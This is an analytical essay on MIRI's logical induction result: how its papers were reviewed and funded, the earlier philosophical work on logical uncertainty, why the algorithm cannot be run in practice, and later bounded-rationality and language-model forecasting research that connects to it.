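| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One reviewer was "not extremely impressed"; the other found the results not particularly interesting |
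| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | One found gaps in the proofs; the other thought it added very little |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews, which the funder did not publish |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | The only outside reviewer was clearly favourable |

Soares's forecasts for the first two papers held up. None of the four outside verdicts on them was "good", and his numbers implied a 54% chance of that outcome if the verdicts were independent. MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative and mostly in line with his predictions, which he had made with low confidence.

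Soares was too pessimistic about the HOL paper. He was too optimistic on one point about *Asymptotic Convergence*, having written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called its result incorrect. One outside reviewer found several problems in the proofs and concluded that the paper had not established its results, though they suspected that the proof could be repaired. Soares conceded that it was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor, a co-author, posted clarifications.

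Soares also foresaw the complaint that the paper didn't use standard shortcuts from online learning, the study of forecasters that improve as answers arrive. The reviewer who found the gaps asked why it hadn't used a common method that gives each of several predictors a weight, cuts the weight when the predictor errs, and takes the weighted average of their forecasts. Soares replied that the paper contains an example built to defeat this method. In the example, forecasts come in long runs that each depend on one fair coin toss, much like the blocks of sentences tied to a single digit of pi, so the weighted average ends up following whichever predictor happened to be right about the latest toss.

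This exchange supports another of MIRI's predictions, that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the work was good. If that were entirely true, the poor reviews would be no evidence of the work's quality, because good and bad work would receive them equally often. The HOL paper is a reason to doubt that it is entirely true, because its outside reviewer understood and admired it without a long conversation with MIRI. But that paper belonged to an established specialty with experts who could judge it, while the work on logical uncertainty didn't fit neatly into any field.

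### Whether the right papers went out for review

Gregory Lewis, who had been publicly disappointed with MIRI's output since 2012, raised this with Soares on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2016. Lewis argued that everyone knew donors worried about the technical quality of MIRI's work, and that MIRI should therefore have sent whatever looked best by academic standards.

Soares replied that Beckstead had asked for MIRI's most important results, and MIRI had not chosen them to look difficult. MIRI counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as a single result, but the reviewers assessed them separately. MIRI had also offered a paper on players who learn about each other through reflective oracles. Soares had put its chance of a "good" from outside reviewers at over 40%, higher than for any of the four papers they read, but the funder left it out because it did not meet other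 criteria. At the funder's request, the selection also favoured work by newer staff, to help the funder judge what an additional hire might contribute.

Soares also thought there had been an honest misunderstanding. He had tried to warn Beckstead that the papers contained little evidence about MIRI's technical ability. The funder's staff apparently took him to mean only that the outside reviews would be uninformative, and they gave considerable weight to their own advisers' reviews of the same papers.

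He agreed that both papers were technically unimpressive, and said the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week. He thought the impressive step came earlier, when Garrabrant separated the two abilities and saw that the obvious methods for them conflict. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who donated to MIRI that year, similarly thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair if it was meant to cover building a theory as well as proving theorems.

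Steinhardt, one of the advisers, answered that the reviewers had cared about theory. He pointed to an outside review of *Inductive Coherence* in which the reviewer asked why the paper's definition picked out the right properties. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the review had covered theory-building more than he had realized. Steinhardt's example is a good answer for that paper alone, but it doesn't address an insight that came from comparing two papers.

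In the reviews that Open Philanthropy published, one adviser saw little value in *Inductive Coherence* itself but found MIRI's trouble in reconciling its two notions of good reasoning more interesting, and "could imagine that panning out". An outside reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* did not expect its methods and results to lead to significant future work. According to MIRI, the two papers had already led to logical induction by then.

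The advisers were also too pessimistic about speed, at least for this problem. Some of them had thought that solving the agenda's problems could be beneficial but that progress would be difficult. An idealized solution to one of those problems already existed and only needed to be written up. But this is only one error, and the outside reviewers' forms covered how hard the finished results would be to derive, not how soon the next ones would come.

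### One very favourable review

Open Philanthropy renewed its support in October 2017, sooner than planned, with $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the first grant and not far below the annual sum Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016.

The funder's main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. The machine learning community generally rated the reviewer as outstanding, as did at least one of the funder's close advisers. The funder had never before found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

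The review changed the funder's view of the research's quality much more than its view of the research's relevance. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the research's value, and that same year Dewey published his own doubts about applying the theory. But the funder now saw a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". These views are compatible, because a small chance of a very large benefit may justify a grant even when the work most likely won't help. The funder also said it would not generally give that much to a lab because of one such review. It did so here partly because it already valued MIRI's thoughtfulness and distinctive perspective.

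One expert's enthusiasm is weak evidence, particularly when outsiders can't examine the argument. A critic who later asked the funder about its criteria learned that it did not have permission to share the reviewer's name or reasoning. The critic thought a panel should have made the assessment, and noted that no peer-reviewed journal had yet published the paper. A panel would have been more convincing, because a funder that keeps consulting experts is likely to find an enthusiastic one eventually. Still, the reviewer judged favourably the result that MIRI considered its best, which no outside reviewer had judged in 2016.

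The funder's other reason for the increase was unrelated to logical induction. It had made several more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach. The amount also depended on MIRI's plans. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020, and the increase was conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere.

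Later grants make the size of Open Philanthropy's support seem an even poorer measure of its opinion. It gave about $2.65 million more over two years while seeing the basic pros and cons much as before (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019). A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy then granted $7.7 million in 2020.

### The bet between Lewis and Shulman

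After the 2016 review, Lewis argued that MIRI could hardly hope for a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with it before and Dewey had studied its research at length. If they were still unconvinced, he thought the more likely explanation was that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or not doing much good research. He bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that the funder's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice.

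Shulman won and sent the $1,000 to MIRI. Lewis conceded with good humour, writing that MIRI was evidently doing better on a crucial problem than he had supposed. He also lost a similar bet to another forum member, who described it in *Bet Payoff 1*. In that bet, Lewis had wagered that within two years the funder would not report either greater confidence in MIRI's impact or a larger grant, but the 2017 announcement came four months later.

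Shulman took the optimistic side of the bet, although in 2013 he had doubted that MIRI had even a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe. The bet was about a funder's next opinion, so he could expect MIRI to produce work that impressed a good judge and still think it unlikely to make advanced AI safe. Lewis had said that good papers, esteem from others in the field, and interactions with industry would persuade him that MIRI's unusual insights were worth paying for, and the anonymous review provided some of that esteem.

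## Whether the problem was hard or only neglected

The optimistic argument begins with the claim that logical uncertainty looked intractable, and the main evidence for this is the problem's age. I. J. Good had recognized it in 1950, and it was still open in 2015. But a problem can stay open that long either because able people keep failing to solve it or because hardly anyone tries. Suppose a solution takes one person ten years of full-time work. If the world's philosophers together spend a fifth of a working year on it annually, the problem stays open for fifty years, whereas a full-time team of five solves it in two. The team's speed would then be a reason for optimism about other neglected problems, but not about problems that many people have already attacked.

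### What philosophers asked for

Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 how to assign probabilities to sentences containing words like "every" and "some". Under his rule, the probability that every number has a property ψ is the limit of P(ψ(1) and ψ(2) and … and ψ(n)) as *n* grows, so a reasoner who is certain of each instance is also certain of the general claim. Garrabrant and colleagues took their notion of coherence from Gaifman. But a coherent reasoner already knows every theorem, so Gaifman's theory doesn't describe one who is still working theorems out.

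In 1967 Leonard Savage and Ian Hacking each asked for a theory of probability better suited to human reasoners. Savage wanted the theory to account for the effort of thinking, and Hacking proposed weakening the Dutch book argument. Garrabrant and colleagues also credit Savage with an early version of the requirement that a reasoner with no better information should go by how often similar claims are true. They found Hacking's methods unsatisfactory but called their own approach quite similar to his in spirit. The general idea behind logical induction was therefore in print 49 years before the result.

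Clark Glymour came at the subject from the philosophy of science in 1980. On the standard Bayesian account, as Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, sets it out, evidence E confirms a theory T for a person when P(T | E) > P(T). Now suppose the person already knows E, so that P(E) = 1. Then

P(T | E) = P(T and E) / P(E) = P(T),

and E confirms nothing. Yet astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain, and physicists counted this old fact as strong evidence for general relativity.

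Daniel Garber replied that physicists had learned a new logical fact, that the theory implies the shift. If a person can be unsure of this fact beforehand, discovering it can raise the probability of the theory. Richard Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, built on Garber's treatment and described the puzzle as one about the "new explanation of common knowledge". Eells later found flaws in Garber's arguments and in Hacking's solution.

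These philosophers mostly wanted to know whether a rational person may be unsure of a logical fact, and how learning one could support a theory. Garber's approach permits a probability between 0 and 1 for "T implies E" but doesn't specify the value. In 2004 Gaifman went further by requiring coherence only within the sentences and deductions that a reasoner is considering, and he sketched a way to assign probabilities to statements of arithmetic. He did not supply an algorithm with guarantees about how its probabilities improve as proofs arrive.

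So MIRI solved a somewhat different problem from the one that had been open for decades. Garrabrant and colleagues did not claim to have settled Glymour's puzzle.

### A wish list that no computer could satisfy

Marcus Hutter, John Lloyd and two co-authors came closer to what MIRI wanted. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), they turned a list of desirable properties, including Gaifman's, into technical requirements and proved that some assignment of probabilities meets them all. They also worked out when beliefs about a few sentences can be extended to beliefs about every sentence. The paper ends by briefly discussing how reasoning machines might approximate the theory.

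Under mild assumptions, any computable method that becomes certain of every true sentence with the same logical form as Goldbach's conjecture will also come to disbelieve some true sentences with the form of the twin prime conjecture. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 passes a test that a computer can carry out. The twin prime conjecture has a more complex form, because it says that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the result at a week-long MIRI workshop with eight participants in July 2013, and MIRI released the write-up in December 2014.

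If a twin-prime-like sentence is false, there is a number N beyond which no pair exists. "No pair exists beyond N" is then a true sentence of the Goldbach kind, so its probability goes to 1 and the probability of the twin-prime-like sentence goes to 0. Suppose the method also kept the probability of every true twin-prime-like sentence above 0. Such a sentence would then be true exactly when its probability eventually stays above some positive level. That would give a general way to turn questions of the form "is there a *y* for every *x*?" into questions of the form "is there an *x* that works for every *y*?" Logicians have long known that no general way exists, so the method can't keep all the true sentences above 0.

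This theorem is evidence that the problem was hard, because it showed that part of what people had been asking for was impossible. Someone had to discover this before anyone could ask for something better.

Demski had published his own proposal in 2012. It builds a theory by drawing sentences at random, short ones more often, and keeping each sentence that is consistent with those already kept. A sentence's probability is the chance that it ends up in the theory. A computer can approximate this assignment of probabilities, unlike Hutter's.

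Demski's method had two serious weaknesses, one of which Soares described in his replies to Open Philanthropy's reviewers. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and the method treats them as independent. If each had a 90% chance of being accepted, the chance of accepting the first hundred would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000, and the chance of accepting them all would be zero. A reasoner that starts by assigning a statement zero probability cannot later learn that the statement is true.

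The other weakness came up at MIRI's December 2013 workshop. Benya Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* called Demski's the best previous proposal and presented a problem on which it fails. Suppose you learn that a property Q holds for exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰. You should then be about 90% confident that an arbitrary number in that range has Q. Demski's method gives only about 50% for a number with a short description, because its random process tends to reach such numbers early and decides whether they have Q by something like a coin toss. The 90% rule allows 10⁹⁹ exceptions, so it doesn't constrain the process until long afterwards.

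### Two half-solutions

Scott Garrabrant later wrote a month-by-month account, *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. He started thinking about the subject around June 2013, and in December he described a proposal to Demski, who he thought was just a smart person at his local discussion group. Demski turned out to be "almost the only person" attempting the same thing, and had a better proposal. The two started a local research group in April 2014 and tried to prove that Garrabrant's method worked, but gave it up after noticing that certain observations could make a probability fall drastically.

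In the second half of 2014, Garrabrant set the group a challenge that he called the Benford test. Benford's law says that in many collections of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1. On a logarithmic scale, the interval from 1 to 2 covers log₁₀ 2, or 30.1%, of the distance from 1 to 10, so numbers spread evenly on that scale begin with a 1 about that often. Garrabrant wanted an algorithm that would learn to assign about this probability to the claim that an enormous number from a rapidly growing sequence begins with a 1, when there isn't time to compute the digit. The group failed for about six months. In March 2015 he found an algorithm that passed, but he considered it "really hacky and ugly".

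Garrabrant then noticed that the method's probability for a single sentence might never converge, even though the method could learn frequencies. The probabilities from Demski's method did converge to a coherent limit, but it could not learn frequencies. Around May 2015, Garrabrant set out to get both properties at once, hoping this would force him to find something less hacky.

He and his colleagues first strengthened each half:

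- **Respecting logical relations.** In July 2015 Garrabrant defined inductive coherence, a stricter requirement than coherence in the limit. A couple of months later, Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's method does this.
- **Learning frequencies.** By January 2016 Garrabrant could pass a stronger version of the Benford test, using a lemma that Jessica Taylor had proved for a separate project. The algorithm scores forecasters only on widely spaced predictions, so that one lucky coin toss can't make a forecaster look right a million times. The trader who never holds more than one unsettled share takes a similar precaution.

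In April 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* described the papers' results as perhaps MIRI's most significant of the past year. Soares wrote there that the remaining problem was to find a single algorithm with both properties.

### The idea came before the public question

By then Garrabrant had the answer. According to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, he saw in February 2016 that both properties are special cases of one condition, that no gambler who starts with finite wealth and sees the probabilities each day can win an unlimited amount. If the prices of a claim and its negation settled at 60 cents each, one gambler would sell both, collect $1.20 and pay out $1. Another would profit if the market got the frequencies wrong.

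Garrabrant told the office, and Taylor pointed out that they could require the gamblers' strategies to be continuous, as MIRI researchers had done in their work on reflective oracles. The same day, the two of them proved that there is a market no continuous gambler can exploit, and checked that this was enough for both properties. Their first algorithm already had nearly all the properties in the final paper. The group spent the next six months cleaning up the theory, and for much of that time weren't sure they wanted to publish it.

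This chronology changes two pieces of evidence for optimism. In his September announcement, Soares placed Garrabrant's discovery about six months after MIRI described the open problem. Garrabrant dates it to February, about two months before the April post that posed the joint problem publicly. He was writing from memory and corrected this date after a reader questioned it, but February fits the rest of his timeline.

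The second piece of evidence is Soares's test of whether MIRI would make concrete progress within four years. He posted it in the same month as the discovery, but Garrabrant doesn't give the day of the discovery, so Soares may have written the test just before or just after it. The test is therefore much weaker evidence than a forecast that clearly came first. Soares did say in June 2015, about eight months before the discovery, that he would be thrilled by progress on any one topic within five years.

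### How much work it took

How fast MIRI solved the problem depends on when the clock starts.

| Starting point | Time to the idea, February 2016 | Time to the paper, September 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Soares's five-year hopes, June 2015 | 8 months | 15 months |
| Garrabrant's attempt to join the two halves, about May 2015 | 9 or 10 months | 16 or 17 months |
| Garrabrant's first thoughts on the problem, June 2013 | 2 years 8 months | 3 years 3 months |
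| Demski's proposal, December 2012 | 3 years 2 months | 3 years 9 months |
| Hacking's weaker Dutch book, 1967 | 49 years | 49 years |
| Good's statement of the difficulty, 1950 | 66 years | 66 years |

Calendar time also doesn't show how many people were working on the problem. MIRI's *Research Workshops*, a list of past meetings with dates and participants, includes five workshops between July 2013 and August 2015 that dealt at least partly with probabilities for logical statements. Altogether 39 people attended, not including Garrabrant, for about 290 person-days, or a little over one person's working year. Less than that went to logical probabilities, because the workshops also covered other topics. MIRI published seven technical reports from the December 2013 meeting, and only one has a title that clearly refers to inductive reasoning about mathematics.

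Most of the work happened elsewhere. If Garrabrant and Demski each gave half their time from December 2013 to February 2016, they put in a little over two years in total, and other staff and collaborators may have contributed the same amount. Five authors working full time for the last six months would add two and a half years. The total is about eight working years, but nobody recorded the hours, so the estimate is better given as a range of five to ten.

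The older effort is even harder to measure. The logical induction paper cites roughly a dozen philosophers and logicians who wrote on the problem from 1950 onwards. If each spent a full year on it, together they put in about a fifth of a working year annually. If these guesses are right, MIRI and its collaborators did nearly as much work in about four years as philosophers and logicians had done in six decades.

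Three or four years is the fairest figure to use when predicting how long a small team would need on a comparable problem. The fifteen-month figure starts after Garrabrant had a working algorithm for half the problem, and the five-decade figure mostly counts years when almost nobody was working on it. But three or four years leaves out the earlier work that MIRI drew on. Garrabrant and colleagues call the old Dutch book arguments a key inspiration, and they took part of the case for limiting traders to polynomial time from a 2013 essay by Scott Aaronson. A team without such a literature might need much longer.

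### Hard to state, easy to prove

Neglect can't be the whole explanation. The workshops brought in professional mathematicians such as John Baez, and Garrabrant's own group spent months failing a test he had designed. Many researchers had also worked on related problems, though few were trying to solve this one in general. Garrabrant and colleagues describe extensive related work in AI, including systems called Markov logic networks, which also become coherent in the limit but handle only restricted subjects.

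The problem stayed open mostly because it was hard to say what would count as a solution. Garrabrant and colleagues call this a major obstacle, and explain that researchers had resorted to listing properties that seemed desirable. The tools for the eventual proof were old. Brouwer had published his fixed-point theorem before the First World War, and Ramsey and de Finetti had described degrees of belief in terms of betting by the 1930s. Once Garrabrant had the right condition, the existence proof took a day.

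This matches what Soares had told Gregory Lewis about the earlier half-solutions, one of which had taken less than a week to prove. He said the hard part began with Garrabrant noticing that AIXI fails when it has to reason about itself, and that nobody could easily patch the failure. Garrabrant then had to work out which two abilities AIXI might be missing. In Soares's view, the reviewers had mostly judged the last and easiest step, getting from those ideas to a proof that some algorithm has each ability.

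Soares had a reason to favor this account, since he was answering the charge that MIRI's papers were technically weak. Any easy theorem can be defended by saying that the hard part was thinking of it. But later work supports him, because Garrabrant's gambling condition combined the two abilities he had named. Soares had also published an email, written before the reviews, in which Yudkowsky took the same view. He thought the benefit to the world came mainly from posing understandable problems crisply enough for people to see that they are open.

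Even the final statement may not be the best one. In slides for a talk on the work of Garrabrant and colleagues, Andrew Critch compared logical uncertainty with the theory of rational choice and with probability theory, both of which follow from short lists of axioms. He put three question marks where the axioms for logical uncertainty would go.

The problem was therefore both neglected and moderately hard, and most of the difficulty lay in posing it. This gives the optimists some support, because it suggests that a problem can look hopeless for decades and still have a short solution. But people can see roughly how much of a proof is missing, whereas Garrabrant could not have known in January 2016 that he was a month away from the right definition. That unpredictability counts against the optimists, because a field that depends on such steps may progress quickly or not at all for long periods,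 and its members will have trouble telling which to expect.

### What a quick proof shows now

Garrabrant and colleagues opened their paper with the Riemann hypothesis, as an example of a claim for which mathematicians had quite a bit of evidence but no proof. AI systems proved it in November 2026. Riemann had stated the hypothesis precisely in 1859, so for 167 years mathematicians knew what would count as success, an advantage that researchers working on logical uncertainty lacked.

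In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solutions are only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

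Applying these points to agent foundations is an inference, but the history of logical induction makes it a reasonable one. "Is there a market that no continuous gambler can exploit?" has a checkable answer, unlike "What should we require of a reasoner that hasn't had time to think?" A machine that supplies proofs instantly saves only the time a project would have spent on them, which might be half of the total or a tenth. For the central theorem of logical induction, such a machine would have saved Garrabrant and Taylor a day.

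That comparison understates what the machines could do, however. Garrabrant's group spent six months looking for an algorithm that would pass the Benford test. The search was fairly well defined, and today's systems might have shortened it a great deal. They might also have found the theorem of Sawin and Demski as soon as someone asked whether a computer could approximate Hutter's probabilities. Researchers often learn what to ask for by finding out which requests are impossible, so getting proofs faster should help them pose problems faster too. How much faster depends on how often they are held up by a wrong guess that a proof can expose, rather than by having no guess at all.

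In 2016, a quick solution was evidence that MIRI's researchers had found a good question and could answer it. Now that AI systems can solve hard problems quickly, a fast proof mainly shows that someone stated the problem well. To judge whether agent foundations is tractable, we would have to look at how often its researchers produce definitions that capture what people wanted. Logical induction could be checked independently, because earlier writers had listed desirable properties and ten of them followed from its definition without anyone building them in. On a newer problem with no such list, an AI system could prove many theorems about a definition without giving anyone a reason to think it was the right one.

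## Whether the idealized solution has reached practical systems

A definition can capture what people wanted and still be of no use to an engineer. Garrabrant and colleagues admitted that their algorithm had an "abysmal runtime" and left its practical value as an open question. Daniel Dewey worried that approximations of such theories would lose what made them attractive. We can now check this against ten years of later work.

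### Why the algorithm can't be run

"Logical Induction" gives no running time for its algorithm, because the time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions, which the paper doesn't specify. But the search for each day's prices would alone take far too long, because it tries one list of fractions after another as possible prices and tests each list against every combination of truth values. Even if prices in whole cents were precise enough, ten sentences would have 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, possible price lists, each tested against 1,024 combinations of truth values. Twenty sentences would have about 10⁴⁰ lists and a million combinations.

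Even with a faster way to find prices, the market would still learn slowly, because only one new trader joins each day. If the list runs from shorter programs to longer ones, a program 100 bits long joins on about day 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰. A market that ran a billion days every second would take about 40 trillion years to reach it. The designers could put useful strategies near the front, but they would have to know in advance which ones were useful.

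Traders near the front also have little influence at first. The merged firm can never win more than $1, and its other traders can lose at most $2 in total, so trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars can win at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the twentieth trader with a $1 budget, that is about $6.3 million. If the trader gains 10 cents from each pricing mistake, the proof allows about 63 million mistakes. The algorithm may make far fewer in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

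No redesign could provide a general deadline for learning theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by supposing that a program could compute, for every theorem and every level below $1, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. You could then find out whether any sentence is provable by running two searches at once:

- One search looks for a proof of the sentence. If the sentence is provable, this search succeeds.
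- The other looks for a level and a day past its deadline on which the price is still at or below that level. If the sentence is not provable, its price has a limit below $1, so this search succeeds.

If a program could compute the deadlines, one search would always finish and correctly determine whether a sentence is provable. No program can decide provability in a theory this strong, so no program can compute the deadlines. The same fact prevents anyone from computing a general limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof, so it would be unfair to count this against logical induction in particular. Still, the guarantee that the price will eventually converge doesn't include a computable time by which it will.

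Someone who has only today's forecast from a logical inductor therefore can't use the criterion to judge how far to trust that forecast. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, pointed out that the theory also sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task will take. Both would be useful for judging how dangerous a given machine could be.

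### The limiting prices fail the test

The online post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* argues that a market which used a logical inductor's limiting prices from the first day would not itself be a logical inductor.

The argument uses sentences that the axioms leave undecided to represent guesses at an unknown string of bits. Exactly one of the 1,024 possible guesses at the first ten bits is right. Coherent prices for these guesses add up to $1, so at least one costs no more than about a tenth of a cent. A trader spends $1 on each guess in turn and sells it before buying the next. Because the prices never change, the trader always gets its dollar back and never risks more than that. But $1 buys at least 1,024 shares of the cheapest ten-bit guess, and more than a million shares of the cheapest twenty-bit guess. In each case, all the shares pay out in some world that the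 proofs have not excluded. The trader's possible winnings therefore have no upper limit, which counts as exploitation.

The post concluded that the criterion was probably too strong and suggested two ways to weaken it. One was to ignore winnings in worlds that have zero probability. The other was to require that the trader's wealth grow to infinity, since this trader is down a dollar most of the time and only occasionally looks rich. A commenter corrected a detail of the construction and sketched an argument that the second change would not help. In later discussions, a defender of logical induction described unpublished work on a weaker criterion that constant prices can meet, and said it is equivalent to the original for any market that a computer can run.

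The objection is sound but has no direct practical effect, because no computer can produce the limiting prices. It does show that the criterion would work poorly as a certificate, since a market that starts with a billion days of random prices can pass even though prices that are right about every theorem fail.

### Versions for reasoners with limited resources

Garrabrant and colleagues described an experiment that might narrow the gap between the idealized solution and practical systems. Researchers would choose a limited subject and a collection of very fast traders, then find roughly stable prices with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which is used to train neural networks. They would test whether the result learns to respect logical patterns. Some of the theorems would not hold for a market with weaker traders, but it would learn in the same way. Garrabrant and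 colleagues left the experiment to others, and the main theoretical work on bounded reasoners took different approaches.

One of these routes, from *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016), was published a month before the logical induction paper. For problems too hard to solve exactly, Kosoy treated the answer as a random quantity and asked what expected value a reasoner with limited computing power should assign to it. Roughly, an estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time program has a noticeably smaller average error on questions drawn from the same source. Kosoy proved that such estimators exist in some cases and behave in many ways like ordinary probabilities. This work deals with the same difficulty as logical induction, but does not use a market or depend on Garrabrant's result.

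*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) presents a theory of choice that came closer to something a computer could run. Suppose an agent can choose between 60 cents and a bet that pays $1 if a very remote binary digit of pi is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which doesn't help if it can't do the calculation. A sensible agent that can't predict such digits takes the 60 cents.

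Their agent learns this by holding an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis recommends an option and bids the reward it promises from that option. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and keeps whatever the choice earns. A hypothesis that bets on the digit and bids 90 cents loses 40 cents on average each time it wins the auction, so it runs out of money. One that takes the sure 60 cents and bids 60 cents always breaks even. Every hypothesis gets a small regular allowance so that it can bid again later, in case it was only unlucky.

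This auction takes far less computation than a search for stable prices. If each hypothesis takes time *g*(*t*) in round *t*, the agent can run in time *g*(*t*) × *q*(*t*), where *q* grows without limit but as slowly as its designers like. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, no agent that meets their standard can run within *g*(*t*) itself. Their agent's running time is therefore close to the minimum, though for a different problem. It doesn't give coherent probabilities to every mathematical sentence, and they list getting similar coherence properties as an open question.

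The finite-time weakness remains, because the agent is only guaranteed to behave sensibly in the limit and may value a remote digit incorrectly at the start. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that nobody can do much better in general, because no theory could provide the best way to use a fixed amount of computing, such as ten hours, on every problem. Logical induction partly inspired their work, but their algorithm doesn't use it. They end by asking whether the theory could help people build better real-world systems.

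Theorists still think highly of logical induction. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which is also a theoretical paper, calls it the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty and restates it as a prediction market.

### Betting against language models

The closest practical counterpart to the idealized solution is a test for language models that forecast world events. It checks whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other, which can be done today even for forecasts about 2028, whose accuracy can't be checked until then. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures inconsistency by the profit that a bettor could be sure of making from the forecasts.

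For a question and its negation, with forecasts *p* and *q*, the sure profit in dollars is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The profit is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%, the profit is about 1 cent. At 60% and 60%, it is about 4 cents. Paleka and colleagues set the threshold for failing a check at about 1 cent and applied ten kinds of check to forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Forecasters that were more consistent on average tended to be more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, but weak for others.

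Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a model's answers to several related questions and adjusts them until a bettor can no longer profit from the inconsistencies. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks the program was set to fix, but they did no better on other checks and were no more accurate.

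This measure resembles logical induction but doesn't use it. It checks for a sure profit on a handful of questions at one moment, as in the original Dutch book argument, and combines this check with an existing design for prediction markets. It has no counterpart to logical induction's slow, computationally limited traders.

ArbitrageForecaster's failure is still some evidence for Dewey's view. In the theory, calibration and many other good properties follow once no efficient bettor can exploit the market. In this experiment, protecting against a few chosen bets had no benefit beyond those bets. The evidence is limited because ArbitrageForecaster patches a finished model's answers, whereas a logical inductor learns from its bettors over time. A system that learned this way might generalize better.

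### The 2025 dispute over Solomonoff induction

The practical objection came up again in a 2025 online discussion. One researcher said that agent foundations aimed for a theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. A sceptic asked for examples of such predictions, and said that the field's "persistent failure" to connect ideal models with real systems had made them doubt the models' relevance.

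Another participant answered that they had predicted language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at predicting data drawn from the distribution in Solomonoff induction, and that this had turned out to be true. They also cited a finding by Peter Bloem that training on a task like Solomonoff's improves the prediction of ordinary text. They had not yet looked into Bloem's paper, and they called the evidence "very loose".

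In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) generated training data by passing random characters through a neural network with random weights. Random characters contain nothing to learn, but the network's output has patterns, and some kinds of pattern are common to almost anything a computation produces. Bloem passed the output through further random networks to make it richer, and proved that under suitable conditions repeating this step approximates Solomonoff's mixture of all programs. He then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on about 20 million of these sequences before it had seen any real data.

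The model predicted every test set better than chance. On Wikipedia, a German book and two collections of computer code, it also clearly beat a simple statistical model that predicts each character from the few before it, and larger versions did better. It lost to the simple model on most of the artificial test sets and failed to solve some easy puzzles, such as a string of six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse. Bloem acknowledged that a truly universal model would solve these easily, and that "universal" was a slight overstatement.

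Bloem also continued the training on real text and code. The pre-trained model reached its best performance about a million examples sooner than one trained from scratch, but both ended at about the same level. The pre-training used 20 million artificial examples, so it is worthwhile only if many later tasks reuse the pre-trained model.

The paper supports the reply in one important respect, because it connects an ideal model to a real system, if only in a small way. Bloem used the theory to choose the training data, and the choice had a measurable benefit on real text. This is more than the inspiration Dewey had found in 2017.

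The result doesn't show that ordinary language models work by approximating Solomonoff induction. In other research Bloem mentions, pictures of fractals, or the frames of one long video, were useful training data for vision models, so varied structure of almost any kind may help. He also tried data from a small universal computer running random programs, which is closer to Solomonoff's definition, but this appears to have worked less well than the random networks. He suggests this may be because the networks got more computation in the same time, or because they suited natural language better. Most importantly, the benefit is better prediction, so the sceptic could accept the whole result and still ask how it helps alignment, or how it relates to logical induction, which Bloem does not use.

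### What an approximation keeps

Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, addressed Dewey's question about approximation directly, though for AIXI and Solomonoff induction. The paper works out which of the ideal's guarantees still hold when an agent plans with a learned predictor that only approximates the ideal one.

The danger is that a small average error can hide in rare places. Let η be the approximation's average extra error during training, in bits, and let *w* be the weight that the ideal predictor gives to the environment the agent is really in. The total squared prediction error in that environment is at most

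2 ln 2 × (log₂(1/w) + κη/w),

where κ measures how much more often the agent takes certain paths than the training data did. Take an environment with a weight of about one in a million, or 2⁻²⁰. The first term in the brackets is 20. If η is only 0.01 and κ is 1, the second is more than 10,000. Suwandi proved that this isn't just a loose upper limit, because infinitely many environments can produce errors that grow at this rate. Planning can make matters worse by drawing the agent towards the paths on which its predictor is too optimistic.

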